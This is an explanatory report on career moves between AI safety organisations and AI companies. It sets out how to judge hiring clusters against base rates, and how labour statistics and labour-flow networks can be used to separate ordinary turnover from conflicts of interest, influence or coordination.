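# Career movement between AI safety organisations and AI companies, and how to assess influence through hiring

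## Who moves between AI safety organisations and AI companies

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) move between the companies that build the most capable AI models, the nonprofits that study and test those models, the philanthropic funders that pay for much of the nonprofit work, and the government institutes that advise on the technology. A researcher may test a company's models one year and work for that company the next. Some observers see these moves as a campaign for influence, whether by the companies over their critics or by safety advocates over companies and governments. Others see them as normal job changes in a small field that is growing quickly.

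If four researchers leave the same safety nonprofit within a year and all join the same AI company, the moves alone don't show why. The company may have been hiring heavily and paying well. The four may have been friends, or each may have decided that the company was the best place to do their work. Somebody may also have arranged the moves. All of these explanations fit about equally well, so choosing among them takes other evidence.

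News coverage often reports departures without explaining them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, noted that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic, a rival company. These events may be connected, but their order does not show why the executive left or why the others had.

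### Four kinds of employer

AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, are by far the largest employers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cited the company's registration filing. Reuters, citing a Financial Times story it could not confirm, reported that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the new jobs in product development, engineering, research and sales. Few people at these companies work mainly on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred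 people. Even if this columnist's rough estimate is several times too low, many of the people qualified for a given safety job will already know each other.

Safety nonprofits and evaluators are much smaller than AI companies. An evaluator tests what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, California. It measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given probability of success, where length is the time a human expert needs. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, studies how to keep control of models that may not share their developers' aims. METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. The job board Simplify lists METR's staff at between 51 and 200. Anthropic would be more than 25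 times larger even if METR had 200 staff.

Money is a better measure of philanthropic funders than headcount. The largest in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Between 2014 and that date, it directed more than $4 billion in grants to causes including AI, global health and farm animal welfare. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how their money or careers can do the most good, and many of them rank the risks from advanced AI near the top. The movement recurs in disputes about hiring because its members have funded, founded or staffed many AI safety organisations and also hold posts at AI companies. Observers disagree about whether these people are pursuing a common cause across employers or have similar concerns and so apply for similar jobs.

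Government AI institutes are the newest of the four. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff. The United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Nonprofits, funders and government institutes whose main work is reducing risks from AI all count as AI safety organisations, but they differ a great deal in what they can do to a company, since a funder can pay for criticism of it while a government can pass laws.

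The same cluster of moves can look large to a small organisation and negligible to a big one. If five people left METR for Anthropic, METR would lose somewhere between 2.5 and 10 percent of its staff, while Anthropic would grow by about a tenth of one percent. Fast growth can also produce clusters. A firm that sets out to add 3,500 people in nine months, as OpenAI did, will hire some of them from nearly every neighbouring employer without targeting those employers. Similarly, METR told supporters in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it was investing heavily in hiring, so a run of arrivals there in 2026 already has an ordinary explanation.

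### Directions of movement

A move is one person leaving one employer for another, dated to the day the new job starts. Moves between companies attract the most press. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future powerful AI systems, resigned and joined Anthropic the same month. Lazzaro (2024) remarked in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that his new role sounded almost identical to his old one. Such moves continued in summer 2026, when John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI.

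Some senior people have moved from nonprofits to AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years at Open Philanthropy writing about the risks of advanced AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025 and explained his reasons and reservations in a public essay. In the opposite direction, Beth Barnes left OpenAI and in 2022 started the evaluation project that became METR, which she still runs.

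People also move in both directions between AI companies and government. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in 2024 to become research director of the UK AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. People often call such moves the revolving door, a term for movement between government and the industries it oversees. The term fits only loosely here because neither institute has the powers of a full regulator.

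One person can move in several of these directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center in 2021 (Barnes's project began inside it), and became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. A count of moves will include him at least twice. Anyone studying where the institute's staff came from must classify him as either a nonprofit hire, based on his previous job, or a former OpenAI employee. When the whole group is a few dozen people, that choice can change the apparent size of a pattern.

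People give mixed and often ordinary reasons for moving. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, a survey of the 2026 moves, lists pay, the wish to hold shares before a company goes public, access to computing power, and a say in what gets built. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health, and days later she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. Some researchers also fear that AI will soon automate part of their work, and want to earn what they can before it does. A researcher who moves for reasons like these may also want to influence how the company treats safety.

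### The founding of Anthropic

AI safety and the AI industry were linked years before the present disputes, so it is misleading to describe people as "crossing over" between two groups that were once separate. OpenAI, which became one of the largest AI companies, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a stated concern for safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a safety funder, gave it $30 million and took a seat on its board.

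A group of OpenAI staff left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research. His sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, lists Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish among the other co-founders who came from OpenAI. According to Lazzaro, the group left because they feared that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

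Anthropic's founders saw themselves as acting on a safety concern when they built what is now one of the largest AI companies. Its legal form still reflects this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the company sold shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust elects a majority of the board. The trust's members are to have no financial stake in the company and to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Critics may doubt how much these arrangements restrain a company with thousands of employees and a stock market listing, but classifying every Anthropic employee as "industry" and every METR employee as "safety" will misdescribe many of both.

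Barnes and the Amodeis all used to work at OpenAI, and METR now assesses Anthropic. This connection would exist even if nobody had moved directly between METR and Anthropic. It makes an innocent explanation of later hires more likely, because people tend to hire those they know. It also gives outsiders a fair reason to ask how impartial an assessment can be when the people on both sides have known each other for years.

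### Four claims

Arguments about these moves tend to run together four claims:

1. Many people move from a certain AI safety organisation to a certain AI company.
2. The moves create a conflict of interest.
3. The moves changed what one of the organisations decided.
4. Somebody planned the moves.

Each could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Saying that "many" people have made a move means little without a base rate, which is how often the same kind of move happens in a similar group where nobody suspects special influence. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, which is probably more people than METR has ever employed. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it drew confidential information out of people it was thinking of hiring, but the dispute is not about Apple steering OpenAI from within. Apple employs a huge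 number of engineers, and a fast-growing technology company will hire a lot of them. To show that a flow from a safety nonprofit is unusual, a critic needs to know how many people worked there, how many left, where else they went, and what happened at comparable employers over the same period.

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could affect their official judgement, whether or not it does. One person is enough to create a conflict, so the number of people involved hardly matters. The relevant evidence is who judged what and when, and what they stood to gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish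 its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than if they could see that evidence, which is why the question of conflicts of interest arises.

Suppose that a researcher on such a project hoped to work for Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion after its shares began trading in November 2026. That averages almost $44 million each, although the distribution is surely very uneven and a new recruit would get far less than an early one. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of the companies' models for its work. Those rules cover money that reaches the organisation,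 but an individual's hope of a future job calls for a separate rule, such as taking anyone who is in talks with a company off work that concerns it.

The third claim is about influence, meaning a change in what an organisation or person does that would not have happened without the move. Influence is harder to establish than a conflict because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A company that hires a safety researcher and then delays a product might have delayed it anyway. Influence can also run in either direction. The researcher may make the company more cautious, or the prospect of jobs there may make the researcher's old colleagues criticise it more gently. Ideas can also pass from an evaluator to a company without anyone changing employer, as happened with the responsible scaling policy, under which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards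 as its models become more capable. METR, an evaluator, helped to prototype this kind of policy, and Anthropic published one in 2023.

The most common mistake in assessing influence is to overlook selection, where people join an organisation because they already share its views. When Leike left OpenAI, he said that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so his concern for safety after joining Anthropic is not evidence that Anthropic caused it. Former nonprofit staff who speak well of the company they joined may have changed their minds after arriving, or they may have joined because they already thought well of it. What they said before the move is usually the best evidence of which happened.

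Coordination is an agreement or common plan between two or more parties about who is placed where and for what purpose. A company that decides by itself to recruit from a particular nonprofit is not coordinating in this sense, but it would be if it agreed with a funder that the funder's grantees should take certain jobs. The evidence would be messages, contracts, grant conditions or testimony from a participant. Coordination need not be secret or improper. For example, the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic clearly agreed among themselves to do it, and they were open about why.

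Suppose one of the four researchers who left one nonprofit for one company was still assessing the company's models while discussing a salary with it. The dates of the assessment and of that discussion would be enough to establish a conflict of interest. They would not show whether the conflict changed the result of the assessment, or whether somebody had sent the other three researchers to the company.

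## How often technology and science workers change employers

To judge whether four departures from one nonprofit in a year is a lot, we need to know how many people leave similar jobs anyway. The comparison requires two numbers, the leaving rate (the share of an employer's staff who leave in a year) and the destination share (the share of those leavers who go to one particular employer). Official statistics give a rough leaving rate for the American workforce, and private data firms have published figures for the large AI companies. There is no established figure for either number at AI safety organisations, so anyone judging their departures has to use figures from a related group.

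### The American workforce

Every two years, a US government survey of about 60,000 households asks employed people how long they have worked continuously for their current employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2024* (2024) put the median at 3.9 years in January 2024, the lowest since 2002. By January 2026 the median had risen to 4.1 years, the first increase between two surveys since 2012, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026). At that point, 20.6 percent of workers had been with their employer for a year or less.

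National figures don't show computer workers changing jobs unusually often, despite their reputation for it. In January 2024, people in computer and mathematical occupations had been with their current employer for a median of 4.3 years, slightly longer than the median for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median years of tenure with current employer*. The computer and mathematical category includes IT staff at banks and hospitals as well as workers at technology companies. The median for life, physical and social scientists was 3.7 years, down from 5.0 in 2014. The median for federal employees was 6.5 years, according to the Bureau's *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025).

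Age accounts for much of the variation in tenure. In January 2026, median tenure was 3.0 years for workers aged 25 to 34 and 9.6 years for those aged 55 to 64. People who spend longer in education start work later, so their tenures are shorter at first. Among 25- to 34-year-olds with a doctoral or professional degree, the median in January 2024 was 1.9 years. If most researchers at a young AI safety nonprofit have been there for less than two years, their tenures are similar to those of other highly educated people their age.

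### Why median tenure is not a leaving rate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that the survey measures how long people have been with their employer so far, not how long they will eventually stay. A median tenure of 4.1 years therefore does not mean that people typically leave after about four years, just as the median age of a town's residents is not their life expectancy.

Tenure also depends on how fast an employer is growing. Suppose that staff leave at a constant rate *q* and that headcount grows at a constant rate *g*, both measured as continuous annual rates. The group hired *t* years ago was smaller than this year's intake by a factor of e^(−*gt*), and a fraction e^(−*qt*) of it remains. The median tenure of current staff is then

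ln 2 ÷ (*q* + *g*), or about 0.69 ÷ (*q* + *g*).

If an employer is not growing, a median tenure of 4.1 years implies that about 16 percent of its staff leave each year. An employer that doubles in size every year and loses only 10 percent of its staff annually has a median tenure of about ten months. An employer of constant size would have to lose more than half its staff every year to have a median that low. Short tenures at a company such as Anthropic, or at a nonprofit that is hiring heavily, are therefore poor evidence that people are leaving.

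Median tenure can rise in a recession even though more people are losing their jobs, because employers often dismiss their newest staff first and those who remain have been there longer.

Another government survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), counts departures directly. In September 2026, separations, which include resignations, job losses and retirements, equalled 3.3 percent of American jobs. The monthly rate was 3.4 percent in the information industry, 4.2 percent in professional and business services and 1.1 percent in the federal government.

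Multiplying the overall monthly rate by twelve gives about 40 percent a year, although only a fifth of workers have been in their jobs for a year or less. The figures differ because one survey counts separations, while the other measures how long current workers have been in their jobs. If three people in turn take and leave the same restaurant job within a year, that adds three separations, but the tenure survey includes at most one person in that job. Hotels and restaurants had a monthly separation rate of 6.2 percent, which raises the national rate. An annual rate of 40 percent would be a very bad benchmark for a research organisation, since it would make almost any number of departures look normal.

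How often workers leave their jobs depends on the year as well as the occupation. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, calculated from federal personnel records that about 317,000 permanent employees left the US government in 2025, more than twice the usual number. More than 130,000 of them accepted an offer of deferred resignation. The departures amounted to about 15 percent of the roughly 2.17 million permanent employees at the start of the year, compared with perhaps 7 percent in an ordinary year. By 2026 departures had returned to about their usual pace. An official's departure from a federal AI post in 2025 was therefore less surprising than one in 2023 or 2026 would have been, although the high departure rate does not explain why the official chose one AI company over another.

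### Silicon Valley and non-compete clauses

National averages hide differences between places, and many of the organisations in this field are in or near San Francisco. *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) tested the common belief that people there change employers unusually often. It found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than similar men in computer clusters outside California.

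One possible explanation is that California courts do not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Computer workers in other parts of California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley. Because these other clusters share the Valley's law but not its particular culture, this suggests that state law has some effect. Outside the computer industry, however, Californians moved no more often than people in other states, which suggests that the law is not enough by itself to raise mobility.

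The economists' other explanation is that job-hopping helps the computer industry innovate. When nobody knows which design will succeed, several firms try different ones, and it is useful if workers can then move quickly to the firm with the best result. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* describes this as shifting talent and resources towards better innovations. Rebitzer did not expect this to apply everywhere. According to *In Silicon Valley job hopping contributes to innovation*, frequent moves make sense only where technical uncertainty justifies paying for many experiments, many of which will fail.

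AI research today fits that description well, because several companies are racing to improve similar models by methods that may or may not work. The study is two decades old, though, and covered only men with degrees, so it is better evidence for differences between places than for any particular rate in 2026. It does suggest comparing a safety researcher in Berkeley with other Californian technology workers before comparing them with the whole country.

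Employers elsewhere can delay moves to rivals. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described reports that London-based Google DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on some AI researchers while continuing to pay their salaries. These clauses affect when people move as well as how many do. Researchers who resign months apart but face different waiting periods may start at a rival in the same month and look as if they left together.

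### From universities to industry

Academic researchers were moving into AI companies long before the present disputes began. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced these moves through the employers that researchers listed on their papers between 2000 and 2020. For each year, they assigned each researcher to the institution listed on most of that person's papers. They kept only the 60,701 researchers they could observe for at least five years. About 89 percent had worked only in universities and other non-commercial institutions, 3 percent had worked only in industry, and 8 percent had moved from non-commercial institutions to industry.

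The 8 percent covers each person's whole observed career. Everyone was in the data for at least five years, so the average rate was below 2 percent a year. The 8 percent is probably an undercount, because a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from the records. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT set off the recent hiring boom, so the current rate may well be higher.

When researchers at the five highest-ranked institutions changed employers, 25 percent of their moves were into industry, and the share was lower at less prestigious institutions. Google often hired more than a tenth of the researchers that a leading university lost to companies. Researchers tended to move to industry early in their careers, and those with more citations were more likely to go.

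A comparison can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Researchers in deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, moved to industry at about 1.8 times the rate of other AI researchers when Jurowetzki and colleagues accounted only for basic characteristics such as seniority and gender. The figure fell to about 1.2 when they also accounted for citations, output and connections to other researchers. Most of the difference arose because deep learning researchers were also highly cited and well connected. The same could be true of safety researchers. A company that hires many of them may want them for their safety work, or it may want good machine learning researchers of any kind.

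People also moved from industry to universities, though in smaller numbers. A study that counts moves in only one direction will make a two-way exchange look like a one-way loss. This also applies to studies of moves between AI companies and AI safety organisations.

### Retention at the AI companies

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured the share of a company's recruits who were still there two years after joining. It was 80 percent for Anthropic, 78 percent for DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta. If people left at the same rate in both years, Anthropic lost about 11 percent of these recruits a year, DeepMind 12 percent, OpenAI 18 percent and Meta 20 percent. These rates are not far from the 16 percent that the national median tenure would imply for an employer of constant size, so the AI companies were not losing people at an extraordinary rate in those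 years, despite the publicity about a war for talent.

The figures cover people hired at least two years before the analysis, so the most recent joined in the first half of 2023. Fortune's article on the report instead described them as people hired over the last two years, which would include anyone who had started the previous month and had hardly had time to leave. Anthropic was a small start-up when it hired the people SignalFire counted, and people who join a small, mission-driven start-up may be more loyal than the thousands who came later.

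SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always keep up to date. Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page, so the Meta figure covers the whole company, including advertising and sales staff, and is weak evidence about AI researchers. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek, which had not existed for the whole period. It also compared moves between pairs of companies and found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, but such ratios do not measure the share of staff who leave.

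*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results of a newer study by Zeki Data, a British data company. The study covers a narrower group of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and used public information compiled in August 2026. Its sample is closer than SignalFire's to the technical staff of an evaluator such as METR, but it provides no evidence about policy researchers or nonprofit directors.

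Zeki reported how many people arrived at each company for every one who left. In 2025 the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 and had fallen to roughly 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026.

### What a ratio of 22 to 1 means

Anthropic's ratio looks like a measure of loyalty, but a company can raise its ratio simply by hiring more. Arrivals equal departures plus the growth in headcount, so

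arrivals ÷ departures = 1 + (growth in headcount ÷ departures).

A company that stays the same size has a 1 to 1 ratio of hires to departures, even if almost nobody leaves.

Zeki estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by 152 percent a year. At that rate, a staff of 1,000 would grow to 2,520 in a year. With 22 arrivals for every departure, the company would have hired about 1,592 people and lost about 72, or about 4 percent of its average headcount of 1,760. The same calculation gives a leaving rate of about 14 percent for OpenAI, which grew by 97 percent a year.

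These estimates can be used to separate the effects of growth and retention. Anthropic's ratio would have been about 7 to 1 if it had grown at the same pace but lost people at OpenAI's rate. It would also have been about 7 to 1 if Anthropic had kept its low leaving rate but grown by only 27 percent a year, as DeepMind did. Anthropic needed both rapid growth and a low leaving rate to reach 22 to 1. The calculation is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI are for 2025 alone.

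An annual loss of 4 percent is well below the 11 percent that SignalFire's figures imply. The two firms looked at different staff in different years, and Zeki's figure includes many people who had only just joined. Money may also have encouraged people to stay. Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune that colleagues left partly for the chance to own shares in a competitor before its stock market listing, and those shares also give the competitor's existing staff a reason to stay. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after Zeki had compiled its data, so Anthropic's earlier leaving rate may be a poor guide to its rate in 2027.

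Counts of departures from a single team also need to be converted to annual rates. According to Zeki, the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, had 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left the company. Over five years, that works out at about 11 percent a year, the same as the rate for Anthropic's recruits in SignalFire's figures. Several of the 13 left close together in the summer of 2026, which the average conceals. A critic could fairly ask why, but the total does not show that anything unusual happened that summer.

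Zeki's study also has the best available data on where departing staff go. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the study, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. So if a quarter of the researchers leaving another organisation join Anthropic, that matches the share at DeepMind, a large competitor with no special ties to Anthropic. People leaving a safety nonprofit might choose Anthropic even more often without anyone steering them, because they have already chosen to work on safety and the company presents itself as unusually concerned with it.

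### AI safety organisations

None of these studies covers AI safety organisations. SignalFire and Zeki looked at companies, and the government surveys do not separate nonprofits such as METR or Redwood Research from other employers. There is no established leaving rate for the nonprofits, the funders or the government AI institutes, and no reliable figure for the share of their leavers who join AI companies. There is therefore no direct benchmark for judging whether the number of people who go from METR to Anthropic is unusual.

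Training programmes are a partial exception, because they track what their participants do afterwards. MATS, one of the best known, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months of work on AI safety. Everyone leaves when the programme ends, so a leaving rate would be meaningless, but data on where alumni go could show how a group of newly trained safety researchers divides between companies, nonprofits and government.

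Such figures are easy to misread. A graduate who joins a safety team at Anthropic works both in AI safety and at an AI company. The programme can count that person as a success for the field, a critic can count them as a recruit for industry, and both are correct. Estimates of the field's size similarly depend on whether they include safety teams inside companies. Alumni who have stayed in the field may also be more likely than those who have left to answer a survey from their old programme.

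Until someone publishes better data, the most sensible stand-in for a safety nonprofit's leaving rate is probably the 11 to 20 percent a year implied by SignalFire's figures. A nonprofit's rate could be above that range because it cannot offer shares that may make its staff rich, and because some of its researchers may have fixed-term fellowships. It could also be below the range because of staff commitment to the work. Rates at small organisations are especially uncertain, since one extra resignation among 50 employees raises the rate by two percentage points.

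An organisation could settle much of this, without naming anyone, by publishing how many people it employed each year, how many left and what kind of employer they went to. Until then, readers have to choose among the figures below, which are ordered roughly from the widest group to the narrowest.

| Group | Period | Figure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US employees | January 2026 | Median tenure of 4.1 years | EconoTimes | Measures time served so far, not departures |
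| US computer and mathematical workers | January 2024 | Median tenure of 4.3 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Includes IT staff in every industry |
| US life, physical and social scientists | January 2024 | Median tenure of 3.7 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Covers many fields unlike AI |
| All US jobs outside farming | September 2026 | 3.3 percent separations a month | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Counts the same job several times if it turns over often |
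| Permanent US federal employees | 2025 | About 15 percent left | Haddad | An exceptional year, with over twice the usual departures |
| College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry | Published 2005 | More moves than in computer clusters outside California | Fallick and colleagues | Old, and limited to men |
| AI researchers who publish | 2000–2020 | 8 percent moved from academia to industry during their observed careers | Jurowetzki and colleagues | Misses people who stop publishing |
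| Recruits at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 2025 report | 80, 78, 67 and 64 percent still there after two years | SignalFire | Relies on LinkedIn profiles; Meta figure covers the whole company |
| Technical staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | 2025 | 22, 5.7 and 3 arrivals per departure | Zeki, in Nolan | Rises with growth as well as loyalty |
| Technical staff who left DeepMind | Year to August 2026 | 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta, 14 percent to OpenAI | Zeki, in Nolan | One company only; excludes managers and policy staff |
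| AI safety organisations | – | No established rate | – | Must borrow a rate from another group |

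## How researchers and journalists trace job moves

Nobody publishes a complete register of job moves in AI, so anyone who wants to know how often staff leave an AI safety organisation, or what share of them go to each destination, has to estimate this from records made for other purposes. Each kind of record covers some people well and misses others, so a gap in the records can look like a pattern in the moves.

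### Public records and their gaps

Online professional profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, cover more people than any other source. They list employers, job titles and dates, so a researcher can follow a whole career. But some people leave out short jobs or take months to add a new one. For *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had employment records up to 2024 but ended their analysis in 2022 because coverage of job changes got worse after that year. Profiles may therefore be least reliable for recent moves, which attract the most debate.

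Scientific papers list their authors' affiliations, which helps trace researchers who keep no profile, but it is hard to tell which names belong to the same person. Jurowetzki and colleagues, who studied moves from universities to industry, started with 786,118 AI papers that appeared to have 1,165,913 authors. They thought this number was implausibly high because only 294,000 of the authors had more than one paper, so they concentrated on researchers they could observe for at least five years. A database can miss a job change if it splits one author into two people, or show several false ones if it merges two authors with the same name.

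Jurowetzki and colleagues sorted employers into industry and non-industry by checking their names against a long list of terms associated with universities and government agencies. That works for most AI researchers, but the nonprofit METR has no such term in its name. A program using a rule like this might classify METR as a company and count a move from METR to Anthropic as a move within industry.

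Lobbying records cover policy staff better than researchers. Paid lobbyists in the United States must file quarterly reports and disclose relevant earlier jobs in the federal government. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual check by the auditors who work for Congress, found that 22 percent of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed those jobs. Other people never register. Sunlight Foundation's *All cooled off* (2015) gave the example of Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader who had never registered as a lobbyist, although he had worked for several firms that lobby. An engineer who leaves a government AI institute for an AI company will not normally appear in these filings.

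Officials' financial disclosures are more useful for finding conflicts of interest. According to ProPublica's *How We Compiled Trump Town*, which explains how its reporters built a database of political appointees, the forms cover employment agreements, sources of pay above $5,000 a year, other assets and a spouse's employment income. A form could show that an official holds shares in a company or has arranged to work there. Agencies withheld some forms, and the reporters filled in many biographies from LinkedIn and employers' websites, so the database has some of the same weaknesses as profiles.

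American nonprofits file a public annual tax return, Form 990. It names directors, senior officers and the best-paid employees, lists grants to other American organisations, and gives the number of people the nonprofit employed during the year. Researchers can use that number as the denominator when calculating the rate at which staff leave. The form does not name most junior staff or record where anyone went next, and with extensions a nonprofit can file it almost a year after the period it covers ends.

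Researchers and journalists can use freedom-of-information requests to get government emails and hiring paperwork. These requests have produced evidence about named advisers. For example, Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on documents about Jason Matheny. The requests don't cover the internal files of companies and nonprofits, and agencies can take months to answer and may black out passages.

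Emails can show what happened before a move, which the other records mostly leave out. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Revolving Door Raises New Ethical Concerns* described messages from late 2012 between Google and Ron Medford, a senior American road safety official. The messages suggest that he may have been negotiating a job with Google while arguing inside the government for its views on self-driving cars. His LinkedIn profile would show when he changed jobs but not when the talks started.

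Interviews can supply motives, though people tend to describe their own career choices kindly, and whoever leaks a document chooses which one to leak.

### Building a labour-flow network

A labour-flow network is a map of who hires from whom. It lets a researcher study thousands of employers at once instead of following a few well-known people. Li and colleagues built theirs from about 535 million employment records in 58 countries, which they obtained from Revelio Labs, a data company. Their method has four steps:

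1. Put each person's jobs in date order.
2. Match each job to an employer, and each employer to its ultimate parent company. DeepMind and YouTube both become Alphabet.
3. Record a move whenever two consecutive jobs have different parents, and date it by the start of the new job.
4. Draw an arrow from the old employer to the new one and write on it the number of people who made that move in a given year.

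The result is a directed, weighted graph. It is directed because a move from organisation A to organisation B differs from a move from B to A, and weighted because an arrow representing 50 people counts for more than an arrow representing one.

To decide which moves involved AI workers, Li and colleagues searched each job's title and description for 213 terms and classed the job as AI-related if at least one appeared. Earlier research had found that such lists are precise, but this one includes broad terms such as "semiconductor", "virtual reality" and "robot", as well as "Claude", a common first name in France. The list has no entry for "alignment" or "interpretability", two of the main fields of AI safety research, so an "alignment researcher" counts only if a listed term appears in the description. A job without usable text counts as non-AI.

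Each move is labelled by the job the person leaves, so the AI flow includes a machine learning engineer who becomes a bank manager but not a physicist who joins an AI team.

The choice of parent company matters even more for AI safety organisations, which often split or change their names. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, so a program that treated the two as separate employers would record METR's first staff as leaving the Center together, although they had kept the same jobs. Similarly, when Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, employees who updated their profiles could appear to have changed employers.

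### In-flow, out-flow and betweenness

Suppose that a university, a safety nonprofit, a government institute and two AI companies exchange staff in one year. Four people move from the university to the nonprofit. Two move from the nonprofit to Company A and one to the institute. One moves from the institute to Company A. Five move from Company A to Company B, and three move the other way.

An organisation's in-flow is the number of people who join it from the other organisations, and its out-flow is the number who leave it for them. Company A has an in-flow of 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 and an out-flow of 5.

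Betweenness measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. Li and colleagues define the length of an arrow as 1 divided by the number of people who moved along it, so busy routes are short. For every ordered pair of other organisations, they find the shortest route and check whether it passes through the organisation in question. If several routes tie, they count the fraction that pass through it. They then add up the results and divide by the number of possible pairs:

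betweenness = (sum of the shares of shortest routes that pass through the organisation) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)),

where *n* is the number of organisations. With five organisations, the divisor is 4 × 3 = 12. The shortest routes from the university to the institute, to Company A and to Company B all pass through the nonprofit, so its betweenness is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25.

| Organisation | In-flow | Out-flow | Betweenness |
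|---|---|---|---|
| University | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Nonprofit | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Government institute | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Company A | 6 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Company B | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The nonprofit has the same betweenness as Company A, even though fewer people joined or left it. This doesn't show that the nonprofit is a pipeline from the university to the AI companies, because anyone in the example may have made only part of that journey. The four people who arrived from the university may all still work at the nonprofit, and the two who left for Company A may have been there for years. A critic who calls the nonprofit a pipeline would have to check individual careers to show that people pass through it.

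The figure is also sensitive to missing data, and two missing profiles could account for most of the apparent pipeline. Suppose the researcher missed two people who went straight from the university to Company A. Adding them gives the direct route a length of 1/2, which is shorter than the route through the nonprofit (1/4 + 1/2). The nonprofit is then on only one shortest route, from the university to the institute, and its betweenness falls from 0.25 to 0.08.

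### AI workers' moves between listed companies

Li and colleagues found that a small group of companies was taking a growing share of AI workers. Among companies that received any, the top tenth took 55.8 percent of the moves in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. They also estimated that a company in the United States with twice as many past AI hires as another would attract about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with about 1.95 times for other workers. The difference is small, but it means that large clusters of moves to a few companies can grow without anybody planning them.

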